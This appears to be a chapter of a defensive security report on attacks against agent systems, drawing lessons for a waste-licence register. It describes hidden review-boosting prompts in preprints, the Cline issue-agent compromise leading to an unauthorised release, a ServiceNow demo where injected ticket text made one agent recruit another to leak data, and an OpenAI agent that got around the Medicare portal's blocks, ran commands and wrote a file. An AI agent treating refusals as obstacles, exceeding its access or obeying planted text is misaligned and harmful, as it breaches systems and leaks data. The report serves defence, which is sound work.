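A scientific paper under review may be the closest everyday parallel to a licence application, because in both cases an interested party submits a document and a reviewer recommends a decision. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 preprints (papers posted before formal publication) that contained instructions for AI tools to give positive reviews. The authors had hidden the instructions from human readers with white text or tiny type.

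The hidden text contained instructions for any model a reviewer might use. Human experts were supposed to review the papers, so the instructions could work only if a reviewer had handed the job to a model. One author defended the practice as a trap for such reviewers, and another said that a paper would be withdrawn from a conference. The case shows that respectable authors will try this, but nobody has established that the hidden text changed a decision.

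Turning each page into an image and reading the text from that would be better than rejecting any file with invisible text. The agent would then receive roughly what an official would see. Rejecting the files would cause trouble at the waste office, because scanned documents often contain an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable, and an honest haulier's old certificates may well be scans. Reading from images wouldn't remove hostile text that is visible on the page.

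### From an issue tracker to a software release

In February 2026, an unauthorised entry reached a shared record. Cline is an open-source AI coding tool whose users report problems, called issues, on the code-hosting site GitHub. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to read and answer new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, accepts that this amounted to letting every GitHub user run commands in the agent's environment.

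The issue agent's formal permissions let it read the project's code but not change it, and it didn't hold the keys for publishing new versions. But it shared a cache of files, which automated jobs keep to save time, with the job that built the nightly test release. The release job used files from the cache and held the publishing keys. An outsider who controlled the agent could therefore leave altered files for the release job to pick up. The agent and the release job never exchanged messages, so a data flow diagram that showed only messages would have omitted this path.

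*Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) reports that Cline also required a maintainer's approval for production releases. However, the keys for the nightly test versions could also publish production versions, so anyone who obtained them could bypass the approval.

Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January, but Cline didn't act on it. Nightly jobs began to fail in suspicious ways between 31 January and 3 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate reconstruction, records that an account whose name resembled that of GitHub's automation opened and closed several test issues in a period ending on 31 January.

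Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within about half an hour. Its staff then replaced the publishing keys, but they deleted the wrong key for npm, the public registry from which developers install packages. The registry's management page showed no active keys, so the replacement looked complete. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that some of the keys still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all of them.

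On 17 February, somebody used the remaining key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. According to Rizwan, the only change was that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program users hadn't asked for. Cline's source code was unaffected, and an audit of the other publishing channels found no unauthorised versions.

How the intruder got the key isn't fully settled. Khan considers the issue agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. That route was open and an unauthorised release followed. Planted text probably started the sequence, but this is not confirmed.

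Cline removed the issue agent and stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing keys. It also replaced its long-lived npm keys with a system that attaches a signed statement to each version, identifying the source code and the job that produced it. These statements would expose a release made outside the approved job with a stolen key. Removing the cache matters just as much, because the approved job would still sign a release made with altered files, and the statement would not reveal the change.

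The waste office could have a similar gap if its intake agent and recorder used the same temporary folder or file converter. To check, the red team can leave a marked file everywhere the intake agent can write and see which other components open it. The office should also adopt another of Cline's repairs by trying a revoked key to confirm that it fails. If the tax office cancels a stolen signing key, a test should confirm that gate 1 now rejects records signed with that key.

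### One agent that recruits another

Cline's case involved one agent and a conventional release process. A case with several agents comes from ServiceNow, a business platform where organisations keep support tickets and other records. The Hacker News (2025) covered it in November. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security software for such platforms, demonstrated it on a system he had set up himself, so there was no victim.

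Costello created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and put hostile text in the description of that user's ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, which requires only read access, the text led the agent to recruit a second one that could read and change records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the low-level user's ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to e-mail the contents of records.

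ServiceNow's access rules blocked the low-level user from opening the confidential ticket directly, but they didn't protect it from the agents, which used the administrator's permissions. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem with two agents as deputies instead of one. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout and didn't stop the attack.

Default settings made the recruitment possible. Agents deployed to the same channel joined one team automatically, and each could discover the others. What a misled agent can do is then determined by everything its team can do:

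{read tickets} ∪ {read, create and change records} = {read tickets; read, create and change records}

A review of the first agent alone would have found only read access. The waste office could make the same mistake if a general orchestrator let the intake agent request help from any other component. Its team should list the permissions each agent holds and those it can use through other agents.

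ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation, so customers have to fix the problem themselves. AppOmni recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams and requiring a person to approve each outgoing e-mail and each change to a record. It also recommends its own monitoring product, but the first two measures don't depend on it. Costello reports that the attacks worked only where tools ran without supervision. However, approval by the administrator may be a weak safeguard if the administrator has dozens of routine requests to approve and sees only the agent's description of each.

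### The Medicare portal

In all three of these cases, somebody wrote or could have written text to mislead an agent. In the case of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, nobody misled the agent, and it did damage although nobody directing it intended harm. This is the clearest public example of the last attacker profile in the waste office's threat model. The agent belonged to an outside company, so the office's equivalent would be a stranger's agent at the public portal, not one of its own.

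In June 2026 OpenAI gave an internal agent the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses e-mails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal through which Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides researchers with aggregate Medicare statistics.

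According to OpenAI's notification to the agency about the breach, the agent found that it could, without an account or password, make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up lasting access.

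OpenAI told Information Age that "our models took actions we did not intend" (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent and the agent had found a way around the blocks. Both statements are consistent with an agent that treated a refusal as an obstacle to its task, but they don't establish why it behaved that way. No published evidence suggests that anyone had planted instructions for it.

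It is less clear what the agent did on the other websites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that its contact with three other sites, including the health institute's, appeared entirely normal and had reached only public information. The documents tabled later are compatible with his claim about public information, since the agent's attempt to get non-public data from the institute failed. But that attempt is hard to call normal, and an office that logged only successful access would have no reason to investigate it.

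The test file is the detail most relevant to a register. It proves that the agent could write a file to the server, but not that it could alter the published statistics. The waste office should therefore run its portal on a separate system from its recorder, so that a flaw in a public search page doesn't give anyone access to licence entries.

The failure to detect the breach lasted longer than the access control failure. OpenAI documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It had started the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in a test. It notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by e-mailing an address for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the e-mail arrived.

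Australia announced the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems hadn't detected it. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government platform. Moving the data would address the old portal's weakness, but an agency with several such systems would still need to find the others.

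The delays matter as much as the flaw for the waste office. Its logs should record when a source's request succeeds after repeated refusals, and someone should receive an alert while the activity is under way. The federation's agreement should name a staffed contact for security warnings, because partners could act on a false register entry if a warning about it sat unread for 36 hours.

### No public attack on a government register

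No confirmed attack on a multi-agent system that writes to a government register appears to have been made public by the start of December 2026. The known cases each show part of such an attack. At Cline, an intruder published an unauthorised entry in a registry that others relied on. In the ServiceNow demonstration, text from an outsider led one agent to use another's write access. The Medicare agent entered a government system, but it was a single agent and the system was a portal that published statistics. None of the cases involved a false claim that passed several official checks and then misled another authority.

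The absence of a known case is weak evidence of safety, since few governments run such systems yet. Suppose 20 such systems had each run for a year without a successful attack, and any successful attack would have been detected and published. A success rate of 14% per system per year would still be compatible with that record, by the calculation used for red-team results. In reality, some attacks would go undetected, and a false licence entry would look much like an ordinary clerical error.

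The PYMNTS figures on US federal agencies suggest that exposure will grow before oversight does, but they cover only plans and paperwork. A more useful survey would count how many agents read outside documents, how many can change a record, and how many times in the past year a gate refused an agent's request. An agency that can't provide the last count probably isn't recording refusals.

Reporting rules could eventually provide better numbers. Australia carried out a rapid review after the Medicare breach and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that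 report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, though the deadline isn't yet clear. That protection is sensible, because an agent's operator may be the only party that knows something went wrong.

Police had not opened a criminal investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government published the review's recommendations without its findings, so other agencies know what Australia plans to change but can't check whether their own systems have the weakness that Australia's systems failed to detect.
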